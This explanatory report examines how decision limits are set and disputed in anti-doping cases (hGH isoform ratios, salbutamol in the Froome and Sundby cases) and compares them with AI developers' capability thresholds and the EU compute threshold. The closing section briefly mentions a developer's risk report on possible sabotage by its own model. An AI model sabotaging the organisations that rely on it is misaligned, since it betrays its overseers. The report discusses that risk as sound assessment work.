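They conclude that their results support WADA's limits, but the results show only that the limits are roughly right, and don't confirm them to the second decimal place. Their main figures for men, 1.59 for Kit 1 and 1.38 for Kit 2, are 99.9% points, which allow ten times as many false positives as WADA's target. At 99.99% their limits are 1.90 and 1.53, and the Kit 1 limit is then higher than WADA's 1.81. For women the 99.99% points are 2.12 and 2.08, but these come from only 248 and 86 samples.

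Even the combined study had to extrapolate, because 5,092 readings from clean men should include, on average, only half a reading above the 99.99% point. The study showed the shape of the curve below that point much more clearly, but the limit still depends on the curve continuing in the same way above it.

### Sinkewitz and Lallukka: the limit as evidence

Two other athletes had higher ratios than Veerpalu on the decisive Kit 2 reading, and CAS found against both.

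| | Kit 1 (A sample) | Kit 2 (A sample) | Kit 1 (B sample) | Kit 2 (B sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Limit for men, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 |

Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, gave his sample at a race in Lugano in February 2011. A German arbitrator acquitted him in June 2012, nine months before the Veerpalu award, because the calculation of the limits was not sufficiently documented. Germany's anti-doping agency appealed, and in February 2014 the Court of Arbitration for Sport reversed the acquittal in *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz*. It was his second violation, and the panel banned him for eight years.

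The panel reached this result without relying on the limits. It reasoned that the 2010 limits appeared only in guidelines, which recommended what laboratories should report. The rule prohibits the presence of hGH, which the agency could prove by any reliable means. The arbitrators therefore asked the experts how they would interpret the ratios if they ignored the limits. Six experts for the agency said that the ratios were clearly abnormal and showed the use of synthetic hormone. Sinkewitz's experts said that there were too few data to exclude a false positive, and one of them would only call a violation "likely".

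Sinkewitz also argued that racing 200 km the day before, sleeping badly and giving blood at 6.20 in the morning could have raised his ratio. The panel accepted evidence that exercise and time of day change the total amount of hormone but not the mixture. A study of intensive exercise had found all ratios far below the limits.

With the limits set aside, experts still needed a reference population, because calling a ratio abnormal means comparing it with other athletes' ratios, even if only from memory. Such a comparison is enough when the ratio is higher than any plausible limit. The panel distinguished Veerpalu's case as borderline, but it exaggerated the contrast by swapping the limits for the two kits. Veerpalu's lowest ratio was 19% above the correct 2010 limit for Kit 2, and Sinkewitz's was 39% above it. Expert experience could hardly replace a properly calculated limit for an athlete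 with a ratio of 1.75.

Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, gave a sample in September 2011. WADA described his Kit 1 ratio of 3.74 as the highest that any accredited laboratory had reported. The Helsinki laboratory put its standard uncertainty at 0.19 for Kit 1 near the limit, so measurement error could not plausibly explain the excess. Two Finnish bodies nevertheless acquitted him in 2013 because of the Veerpalu award. The second had the McGill report but would not rely on it, since nobody had published or independently examined it.

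WADA appealed. By the time CAS decided the case in November 2014, the combined paper had passed peer review. The panel held that the paper resolved all three of the Veerpalu panel's concerns. Lallukka said he could not afford to substantiate his criticisms of the new limits, and he did not comment on the paper when the panel invited him to. The panel banned him for two years, credited the 602 days he had already served under provisional suspension, and let him keep his results from the periods when he had been allowed to compete.

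His main legal argument was that WADA could not apply limits from 2014 to a sample from 2011. Sports law, like criminal law, does not normally allow a new rule to make an earlier act an offence. The Court of Arbitration for Sport answered that decision limits are evidence of whether a violation took place, not rules that define one. A tribunal may use better evidence that appears later, just as it may use a new study of how a drug leaves the body. In any case, his ratios exceeded both the old and the new limits.

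The reasoning fits hGH better than it would fit salbutamol. WADA's rules allow inhaled salbutamol up to a set amount, so a change to the threshold changes what athletes may have in their urine. The rules set no permitted dose of hGH. As the Sinkewitz panel pointed out, a ratio below the limit does not make the use of hGH legal; the laboratory just does not report it. The limit WADA chose in 2014 therefore did not change whether an athlete was clean in 2011.

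In August 2012, a new test gave Lallukka a Kit 1 ratio of 1.86. WADA cited the fall from 3.74 as a sign that he had doped in 2011, because a person's natural ratio should not change that much, and the panel noted that he had offered no explanation. But 1.86 is itself above the limit of 1.81, which deserved more attention than it received. He may have used hGH again, or his natural ratio may have been unusually high. Given the uncertainty of 0.19, the true ratio may also have been somewhat below the limit. None of these possibilities explains how 3.74 could be natural, but an unusually high natural ratio would make him the kind of clean athlete most likely to be wrongly accused under a limit based on other people.

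### The limits now in force

WADA has since moved the isoform test from guidelines into a technical document. A 2019 edition replaced one from 2015, according to the notice that Sports Integrity Initiative reproduced. Laboratories must follow technical documents, so the Sinkewitz panel's argument that the limits are only recommendations no longer applies in the same form. The World Anti-Doping Code has also given decision limits a legal presumption of validity.

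The current limits come from the 2021 edition of WADA's guidance, which *Detection of the GH Analogue Redalsomatropin Alfa in Sports Drug Testing* (Walpurgis, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) still cites. For Kit 1, the limit is 1.84 for men and 1.63 for women. For Kit 2, the paper's results imply a limit between 1.75 and 2.03 for men, which is consistent with the 2014 limit of 1.87. A laboratory may screen a sample with either kit but must confirm a suspicious result with the other.

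A well-chosen limit controls false accusations, but it cannot make the test sensitive to every form of the hormone. Walpurgis and colleagues added redalsomatropin alfa, an experimental long-acting version of hGH, to blood samples from routine doping tests. The "rec" assay in Kit 1 barely detected the drug, while the "pit" assay did detect it, so the Kit 1 ratio fell as the dose rose. At 300 nanograms per millilitre, the average ratio for men was 0.02 with Kit 1 and 2.28 with Kit 2. Screening with Kit 1 would miss the drug, and screening with Kit 2 would flag the sample, but Kit 1 could not confirm the result. Laboratories need a different method to detect the drug, and the same researchers have developed one that identifies a fragment found only in it.

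WADA sets separate limits on the GH-2000 score for men and women and for each approved pair of assays. In 2016, laboratories could choose among six pairs. *Statistical Methodology for Age Adjustment* (2016) notes that the score's formula has stayed the same since its introduction, while the limits have changed as manufacturers withdrew assays and researchers tested more athletes. A population-based limit therefore needs new reference data whenever the measuring method changes.

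Neither test has caught many athletes, according to the French article *Growth hormone doping detection*. The article also reports that growth hormone markers were added in late 2023 to the Athlete Biological Passport, WADA's system for following an athlete's blood and urine values over time. Experts can now compare an athlete's score with their own earlier results. This can expose a doper whose natural score is so low that it stays under the population limit even after doping, and it helps a clean athlete whose score is always high. Böhning and colleagues put the average variation of the GH-2000 score within one person at less than 0.6 units, so a sudden large rise is informative even if the score stays below the limit.

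## What can an athlete above the limit still dispute?

An athlete with a reading above the decision limit can argue that the laboratory made a mistake or that the limit is wrong. Someone who takes salbutamol or formoterol for asthma can also argue that a permitted dose produced the reading. That argument cleared the British cyclist Chris Froome in 2018, although laboratory error could not plausibly have explained his result.

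Article 3 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) sets out the rules of proof. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* gives the Code's effective date as 1 January 2027. The organisation that brings the case must prove the violation to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, as in the hGH cases. Where the burden falls on the athlete, the standard is normally the balance of probability, meaning more likely than not.

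### Mistakes in the laboratory

Panels must presume that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's laboratory standard. To overturn the presumption, the athlete has to prove that the laboratory departed from the standard and show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the finding. The second requirement is deliberately less demanding than proof on the balance of probability. If the athlete succeeds, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that the departure did not cause the finding.

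For a threshold substance, an athlete's chance of overturning a finding depends largely on how far the reading is above the limit. Suppose a laboratory's reference solution is 3% weaker than labelled, so that all its readings are 3% too high. An athlete with a salbutamol reading of 1,210 ng/mL should then have had a reading of about 1,175, below the limit of 1,200. Another athlete's reading of 1,430 should have been about 1,390, which is still a finding. Either athlete would first have to discover the fault, which is hard when the laboratory may withhold its validation documents.

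A procedural breach that could not have changed the result is no defence. The Norwegian cross-country skier Martin Johnsrud Sundby tested positive for salbutamol at a race in Davos in December 2014 and again in Toblach 26 days later. The laboratory received the Davos sample on 16 December but did not report it until 20 January, although under WADA's standard laboratories should report results within ten working days. Sundby argued that an earlier warning would have let him apply for a therapeutic use exemption before Toblach. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's July 2016 award, *CAS 2015/A/4233 WADA v. Martin Johnsrud Sundby & FIS*, the arbitrators answered that the deadline was a target and that the delay cast no doubt on the analysis.

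The Code applies a similar test to some mistakes outside the laboratory, such as poor handling of the sample or a failure to tell the athlete when the laboratory will open the B bottle. If the athlete was not told, the organisation can meet its burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

### Why the B sample does not have to exceed the limit

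For the eight threshold substances, the B sample only has to confirm which drug is present. The statistical justification is that the guard band has already allowed for error in the A result, and a second comparison with the same limit would allow for it again. The rule may seem unfair, since the A sample became a finding only because of its concentration.

If both salbutamol readings had to exceed 1,200 ng/mL, the chance of a false report for an athlete exactly at the threshold would fall from 2.3% to about 0.05%. This assumes that the laboratory's uncertainty is 10% and that the errors in the two readings are independent. But the chance of reporting an athlete with a true concentration of 1,400 ng/mL would also fall, from 92% to 85%, and for an athlete at 1,200 ng/mL it would fall from 50% to 25%.

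The B sample can still expose a gross error, such as a mix-up of bottles or contamination of the A sample in the laboratory. If the athlete never took the drug, the B sample will not contain it. The B sample gives much less protection to athletes who use salbutamol. If an analyst prepared the reference solution at half strength, a lawful 700 ng/mL would be measured as 1,400, and the B sample would still confirm that salbutamol was present.

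The 2010 hGH guidelines, by contrast, applied the limits to the B sample as well, because finding a natural hormone again would not show doping. Finding salbutamol again in an asthmatic's urine arguably would not either, so the drug's origin outside the body does not fully justify the weaker B test. A looser numerical check, such as requiring the A and B readings to agree within their combined uncertainty, would catch large errors in quantity without applying the guard band twice. If a laboratory's uncertainty is 10%, its two readings of the same urine should normally differ by less than about 28%.

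### The presumption that the limit is valid

Article 3.2.1 requires panels to presume that analytical methods and decision limits are scientifically valid if they were "approved by WADA after consultation within the relevant scientific community" or have been through peer review. WADA can therefore rely on consultation even if no journal has reviewed how it calculated the limit.

WADA added this presumption in the 2015 edition of the Code. In 2013, the Veerpalu panel required the ski federation to prove its limits were correct. An athlete now has to show that a limit is probably invalid, or that neither condition for the presumption has been met. Veerpalu won by pointing to gaps in the evidence, but that may no longer be enough.

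An athlete who wants to challenge a limit must first notify WADA and explain the grounds. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA may join the case as a party, submit arguments as an outside adviser or provide evidence. If the case is before CAS, WADA can also require the panel to appoint a scientific expert. These rules give the panel better information, but the athlete may have to argue against an agency with more money and access to unpublished studies.

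Minimum reporting levels are even harder to challenge than decision limits. Athletes cannot challenge WADA's choice of a level or of the substances that have one. They also cannot defend themselves by showing that the true concentration may have been below the level, because the laboratory only has to estimate it. A decision limit gives athletes both an allowance for measurement error and a right to contest the science.

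The decision limit for salbutamol is hard to dispute because it is simple to calculate from the threshold and the permitted uncertainty. Critics have focused on the threshold of 1,000 ng/mL and on whether a higher concentration shows that an athlete took too much.

### Proving that the dose was permitted

Salbutamol has a special defence because WADA restricts the dose but can measure only the drug's concentration in urine. Under the 2017 rules, as described in WADA's announcement on the Froome case (WADA, 2018), a concentration above the limit counted as a violation unless the athlete proved that a permitted inhaled dose had caused it. The proof had to come from a controlled pharmacokinetic study, which measures how an athlete's body absorbs and excretes the drug. The 2019 review *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma* notes that the same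 defence exists for formoterol.

The ski federation's instructions to Sundby show how such a study works. The athlete stops taking the drug for a while, if health allows, and gives a baseline sample. Under independent supervision, the athlete then takes the dose declared on the doping control form, if it is within a safe medical limit. The supervisors collect urine at least every two hours, and an accredited laboratory measures the drug's concentration. If the concentration again rises above the limit after a permitted dose, the athlete has an explanation for the original result.

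*Doping Test Reveals High Concentrations of Salbutamol* (2004) describes a Swiss track and field athlete who succeeded in this. He had permission to inhale salbutamol and tested well above 1,000 ng/mL. He exceeded that level again when he inhaled the drug under controlled conditions.

A study that fails to reproduce the result is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Suppose an athlete on a permitted dose has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day. A one-day study would then fail to clear the athlete nine times out of ten. The study would need seven independent days to have a better-than-even chance of at least one reading above the limit. Ken Fitch, an Australian professor of sports medicine who advised the federation on Sundby's case, also doubted the value of a laboratory study done without strenuous exercise beforehand.

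Sundby lost his case even though he completed two studies. He had used a nebuliser, a machine that turns liquid medicine into a mist, to take three doses of 5,000 micrograms within about five hours. The permitted maximum was 1,600 micrograms in 24 hours. His experts argued that much of the drug stays in the machine or escapes into the air, so his 15,000 micrograms were equivalent to about 1,500 from an ordinary inhaler. The federation's doping panel found the rule too unclear to convict him, and WADA appealed.

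The CAS arbitrators held that the maximum refers to the dose on the label. Athletes can read a label, but the amount that reaches the lungs depends on the device, the technique and the state of the lungs. Sundby had admitted taking a labelled dose more than nine times the maximum, so the arbitrators did not need the excretion studies to find a violation. They accepted that he had followed medical advice and had not intended to cheat, and banned him for two months. He also lost his results from both races.

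The studies still bear on the threshold's validity. In London, his corrected concentration peaked at about 4,800 ng/mL after the nebulised doses. In Oslo, he took 1,600 micrograms from an ordinary inhaler within half an hour, which the rules then allowed, and peaked at about 1,480 ng/mL. The two race samples that started the case had contained 1,340 and 1,360 ng/mL, so a permitted dose could put him further above the limit than he had been in either race.

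The formoterol rule, by contrast, counts the dose that leaves the mouthpiece, up to a maximum of 54 micrograms a day. One common inhaler is labelled 12 micrograms per puff but delivers about 9, so six puffs reach the maximum even though the labelled doses add up to 72. An athlete accused over formoterol can therefore use evidence about how much the device delivers, although such evidence did not help Sundby.

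### The Froome case

Froome gave his sample on 7 September 2017 during the Vuelta a España, a three-week race that he went on to win. The raw salbutamol reading was 2,000 ng/mL, twice the threshold, according to Cyclingnews' *Chris Froome's salbutamol defence boosted by scientific study*. He had asthma and said he had stayed within the permitted dose, which was then 1,600 micrograms over 24 hours, with no more than 800 in any 12 hours.

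From March 2018, WADA's rules corrected for concentrated urine. The correction reduced Froome's figure from 2,000 to 1,428 ng/mL, as WADA (2018) stated in a clarification that July. That reduction corresponds to a specific gravity of 1.028, because 2,000 × 0.020 / 0.028 is 1,428.6. Cycling's governing body, the UCI, later disclosed that WADA had been willing to allow for uncertainty in the specific gravity as well. If 1.028 was the measured value, the 0.002 that WADA now adds for this uncertainty would have lowered the figure to 1,333 ng/mL, still above the limit of 1,200.

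Measurement error cannot account for the rest. With a standard deviation of 100 ng/mL, an athlete with a true corrected concentration of 1,000 would produce a reading of 1,428 or more about once in 100,000 measurements. The dispute was over what Froome had inhaled to reach that concentration.

Froome asked the UCI for further tests on his samples to see whether other medicines, his diet or supplements had affected his excretion. The UCI rejected the request as speculative. He then asked WADA in January and March 2018 for the science behind the limit, and WADA replied twice. In April, WADA applied to join the proceedings to defend its rules, but the UCI's tribunal refused. Froome submitted his full explanation on 4 June. Until then, WADA had thought the case called for a pharmacokinetic study and, if necessary, hearings up to CAS.

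Froome's strongest evidence came from tests during the race. UCI's *Q&A response to public comments on the proceedings involving Mr. Christopher Froome* (2018) explains that he had been tested 21 times and could obtain the estimated salbutamol concentrations in his urine over three weeks. These varied considerably even when his dose was low and steady. Shortly before the September test, he had sharply increased the dose to treat a chest infection. WADA concluded that his variable excretion, the increased dose and the run of consecutive tests made the result compatible with permitted use. It informed the UCI on 28 June, and the UCI closed the case on 2 July.

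Nobody carried out a pharmacokinetic study. WADA considered one impracticable because no laboratory could recreate the illness, dehydration, changing doses and weeks of hard racing. The UCI considered one unnecessary because the existing samples already showed how Froome excreted the drug. The UCI's reason is more convincing because the race samples came from the conditions in dispute. WADA's reason would apply to almost anyone who tests positive during a long race.

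The decision also relaxed the standard of proof. The 2017 rule required the athlete to prove that a permitted dose caused the result, but WADA accepted that the result was "not inconsistent" with such a dose. A dose above the maximum could have produced the same reading. Urine is a poor guide to the dose, so WADA may have had no better standard available, but athletes could not have known from the rule that WADA would accept this weaker proof. Sports Integrity Initiative reported that the Dutch anti-doping authority asked WADA that summer to clarify the salbutamol rules.

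The UCI did not publish the data or the expert reports, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified the decision. It argued that details of methods and limits could help athletes cheat. That is a weak reason to withhold an athlete's own excretion figures if he agrees to release them, particularly since WADA already publishes the limits. Critics also pointed to the cyclists Alessandro Petacchi and Diego Ulissi, whose salbutamol cases ended differently. The UCI replied that national bodies had decided both cases, and that each case depends on the rules and science of its time.

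### Laboratory error and the link between dose and urine

Froome's case exposed a source of uncertainty that the guard band does not cover. The guard band allows only for error in measuring the urine, but WADA's rule restricts the dose, and the same dose can produce different concentrations in urine. Some of the drug reaches the lungs and some is swallowed. The body breaks part of it down, and the kidneys pass the rest into a volume of urine that depends on how much the athlete has drunk. The concentration also depends on the time since the last dose and on when the athlete last emptied the bladder.

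An accurate reading can therefore still lead to the wrong conclusion about the dose. Froome's result was not a false report under the definition used for the error rates above, because the concentration in his urine was above the threshold. That definition does not cover whether exceeding the threshold was a valid sign of an excessive dose.

The biological variation is also much larger than the laboratory's. In a 2021 conference poster, *Model-based meta-analysis of salbutamol pharmacokinetics and practical implications for doping control*, Courlet, Mazzoni and colleagues used a model to estimate that the rate at which people clear salbutamol from the body varies by 39% from person to person. Urine production varied by 38% when concentrations were corrected for specific gravity, and by 74% when they were not. The laboratory's uncertainty may not exceed 10%. Combining 38% and 10% by taking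 the square root of the sum of their squares gives 39%, so removing the laboratory's uncertainty entirely would only reduce the total to 38%.

The 2025 review *Performance-Enhancing Effects of Inhaled Medications* likewise describes the urine thresholds as difficult to apply, because excretion varies between people and within the same person. WADA's position in 2018 was that athletes can, in rare cases, exceed the decision limit on a permitted dose. Athletes can therefore defend themselves with a pharmacokinetic study. The guard band places the burden of measurement error on the anti-doping authorities, but this defence leaves the athlete to account for the weak link between dose and urine concentration.

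### How often does a permitted dose exceed the limit?

The International Olympic Committee set the salbutamol threshold in 2001. According to *Medical and pharmacological approach to adjust the salbutamol anti-doping policy in athletes*, it is based on a study from 2000 in which recreational swimmers without asthma inhaled 1,600 micrograms of the drug and gave urine samples at rest. Elite athletes often have asthma, and they give their samples after hard exercise.

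In 2014, Dickinson and colleagues tested the effects of exercise and dehydration on 32 trained, healthy participants who inhaled 800 or 1,600 micrograms of salbutamol in a single dose. After the larger dose, 20 participants had concentrations above both the threshold and the decision limit. The researchers concluded that dehydration of more than 2% of body mass, combined with a single dose of 1,600 micrograms, could produce a positive test regardless of sex or ethnic origin. At the time, the rules set only a daily maximum, so an athlete could comply with the dose limit and still fail the test, as Sundby had complained.

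In a 2015 study, 12 male cyclists with asthma inhaled only 200 micrograms three times a day, and their highest individual concentrations averaged 219 ng/mL. The paper suggested that WADA could lower the threshold to 328 or 372 ng/mL, the upper ends of its 95% and 99% confidence intervals.

Those intervals describe the uncertainty in the average, not the range of individual athletes' readings. The highest reading, about 510, was above both thresholds, although that cyclist had taken well under half the permitted daily dose. As with hGH, the limit depends on the upper tail of the readings, and 12 people are far too few to estimate that tail.

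The most influential critique, *Futility of current urine salbutamol doping control* (Heuberger, van Dijkman and Cohen, 2018), appeared while Froome's case was open. It modelled how salbutamol moves through the lungs, gut, blood and bladder, and simulated 1,000 people who inhaled 800 micrograms twice a day, the maximum allowed at the time. One hour after a dose, 15.4% had a urine concentration above 1,000 ng/mL and 9.95% were above 1,200 ng/mL. The guard band between these two limits therefore removed about a third of the cases, although it was designed to allow for measurement uncertainty.

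These figures are for the worst moment and assume that the person has not emptied the bladder since the dose. Twelve hours after a dose, only 0.7% were still above 1,000 ng/mL. Several of the model's parameters came from dogs and were scaled up to human size, then adjusted until the results matched data from 13 people. In one independent check, the model predicted that 3.0% of people who inhaled 800 micrograms would exceed 1,000 ng/mL in urine collected over four hours, close to the 3.6% (one of 28 people) found in an earlier study.

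Heuberger and colleagues also found that the test misses deliberate doping. They simulated two weeks of 8-milligram tablets, which are banned and can increase sprint power. Most people fell below the threshold within a day of the last tablet, and everyone did within two days. WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, responded that the model contained nothing new because it drew on three well-known studies. The UCI read the paper but did not base its decision on it.

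Courlet and colleagues, two of whom worked for WADA, pooled 13 studies with 796 urine measurements, far more data than the earlier simulation used, and simulated several doses. The table compares their results with those of the earlier simulation.

| Simulated dose | Within the dose rule in 2017? | Share above 1,200 ng/mL | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 µg inhaled twice a day | Yes | practically none | Courlet and colleagues |
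| 800 µg inhaled twice a day | Yes | about 1% | Courlet and colleagues |
| 800 µg inhaled twice a day, one hour after a dose | Yes | 9.95% | Heuberger and colleagues |
| 2 mg by mouth once a day | No | about 1% | Courlet and colleagues |
| 8 mg by mouth once a day | No | 63% | Courlet and colleagues |

The two models' estimates differ tenfold for the same inhaled dose. Courlet and colleagues' estimate is based on more human data, but part of the difference may come from timing, since Heuberger and colleagues chose the hour when the concentration peaks. Under either estimate, an innocent explanation is possible in a case like Froome's. If every test of a rider on the maximum dose had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of at least one result above the limit in 21 independent tests would be 19%. One rider's tests are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why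 the number of tests is relevant.

As with measurement error, the share of findings that are wrong depends on what the tested athletes take. Suppose 10 of 1,000 athletes swallow 8 milligrams a day and the other 990 inhale 800 micrograms twice a day. About six of the athletes who took tablets and ten of those who inhaled would exceed the limit, so most findings would be against athletes who had followed the rules. If the 990 inhaled 600 micrograms twice a day instead, nearly all findings would be against the athletes who took tablets.

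### Fitch's criticism and WADA's defence

Fitch, who helped establish the salbutamol rules, gave evidence for Froome. Cycling Weekly's *WADA defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* reported that he admitted to a "terrible blunder" in the research behind the rules. Fitch (2019) writes that the study behind the threshold was not designed to set one. He counts at least 25 athletes who exceeded 1,000 ng/mL, some after inhaling no more than the permitted dose, and worries that experts and tribunals may not know how unpredictable the drug's excretion can be.

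In its July 2018 clarification, WADA said that two decades of research supported the threshold and that Froome's case gave no reason to change it. It also reported the outcomes of 41 completed cases from 2013 to 2017 that involved salbutamol alone. Eight ended in acquittal and 21 in a suspension. The other 12 included reprimands and cases where the athlete had a therapeutic use exemption or competed in a sport outside the Code. None of the 16 cases that involved salbutamol together with other banned substances ended in acquittal.

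WADA cited these figures to show that Froome's treatment was not unusual, and they support that. They also show that a reading can exceed the threshold with at least 95% confidence and still leave serious doubt about whether the athlete took more than the permitted dose. The share of innocent athletes could be higher or lower than the 20% who were acquitted, because some innocent athletes may have lost when they could not afford a study or reproduce their result, and some who took too much may have won.

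Courlet, Buclin and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of the 2021 poster, broadly support WADA's rule. They conclude that a very high concentration is strong evidence of a violation, but that one near the threshold can come from either permitted or prohibited use. This seems fairer than Heuberger and colleagues' claim that the test cannot distinguish the two, since 8 milligrams by mouth is far more likely than a permitted dose to put an athlete over the limit. But about 99% of people could take 2 milligrams by mouth without exceeding the limit, so the test is nearly useless against that dose.

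Raising the limit would protect more innocent athletes but miss more who had taken tablets. Heuberger and colleagues suggest collecting several timed urine samples, and possibly blood, and measuring a breakdown product that accumulates more after tablets than after inhalation. This would reveal more about the dose but make a routine test much more expensive. In 2021, Courlet and colleagues proposed the simpler change of limiting inhaled doses to 600 micrograms twice a day.

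WADA has since moved in that direction by capping doses at 600 micrograms in any eight hours, although the daily maximum is still 1,600. *Pharmacometric‐Based Evaluation of Salmeterol and Its Metabolite α‐Hydroxysalmeterol in Plasma and Urine* confirms that the urine thresholds remain in force. The dose rule is looser than the proposal, because an athlete can take 600 micrograms, another 600 eight hours later and 400 more after another eight. It still excludes the large single doses that put Sundby and 20 of Dickinson's participants above the limit. An athlete whose sample measures 1,428 today will find it harder than Froome did to show that a permitted dose was the cause.

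## How is an AI model judged to have crossed a threshold?

The salbutamol threshold is a number, though it may be a poor guide to the dose. Most capability thresholds for AI models are instead written descriptions of harm that a model could help people do or of work that it could do alone. The company that built the model usually runs the tests, weighs the results with other evidence and decides whether the model fits the description.

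### Thresholds in words, with a few numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds for its Claude models. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the scarce experts who could develop a new weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could commit serious sabotage in an organisation that relies on them, and those that automate research.

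Anthropic gives rough figures for the higher weapons threshold. The scenario is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. These figures describe the people involved and don't include a test score that would show a model can replace a specialist.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open up new ones. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened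 target given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

Numbers appear mostly in the thresholds for AI research, where a company can refer to a cost or a rate of progress.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Number |
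|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | At a cost within a factor of 5 |
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Two years' progress in one |
| OpenAI | Critical self-improvement | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration of AI research | None ("substantially" faster than in the past) |

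Until October 2024, Anthropic named in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It stopped because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change was reasonable, because a test that was hard for last year's model may be trivial for this year's, whereas a laboratory can measure salbutamol in much the same way for twenty years. But WADA can publish an error rate for salbutamol only because it fixes the quantity to be measured, the limit and the permitted uncertainty before testing begins. Without a fixed test, nobody can work out how often a developer's procedure would give the wrong verdict.

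### The European Union's compute figure

The nearest counterpart to a concentration is the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents.

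For the most common type of language model, a standard approximation gives the training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Developers can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use.

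The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow either method, provided that the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. If the 30% represents two standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is 15%, the same as WADA allows for morphine. WADA's formula would then put the decision limit at 1.3 × 10²⁵. The EU adds no such margin to its threshold. A wrong classification is less serious for a developer than a doping ban is for an athlete, and the developer can contest it by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

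Like a urine concentration, compute only indirectly reflects what the rule is about. Methods improve, so developers need less compute each year for the same ability. Anthropic supposes, in an example in its policy, that efficiency triples in a year. At that rate, a developer could wait a year and match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The amount of training compute is easy to check and hard to dispute, but a regulator can't learn from it whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

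### Acting without a finding in 2025

Developers made their first important decisions under these policies without declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold, but added the protections because it could no longer rule this out. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet.

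OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

It was also becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level research work. It admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model in case the judgement was wrong.

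Part of the evidence in this period was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about how they used the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion on automated research. METR (2026) explained that the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. This criticism leaves open whether the conclusion was true, since a developer with poor evidence that its model is below a threshold may still be right.

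### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is closer to a measurement than its other thresholds are. The company has to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

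Readers of the February 2026 policy could have taken the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, but in April Anthropic made clear that it did not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that shows how large the difference is. The model assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods, so if researchers become twice as productive, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If better methods normally account for half of overall progress and extra training compute for the other half, overall progress speeds up by only about 20%. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast, and researchers would have to be nine times as productive. Cotra estimates that the required productivity gain was four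 to nine times at the start and is perhaps ten times by now, since the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Under the new version, AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, keeping progress steady, does not cross the threshold, however much it contributes. The change fits the company's stated aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was getting close to it.

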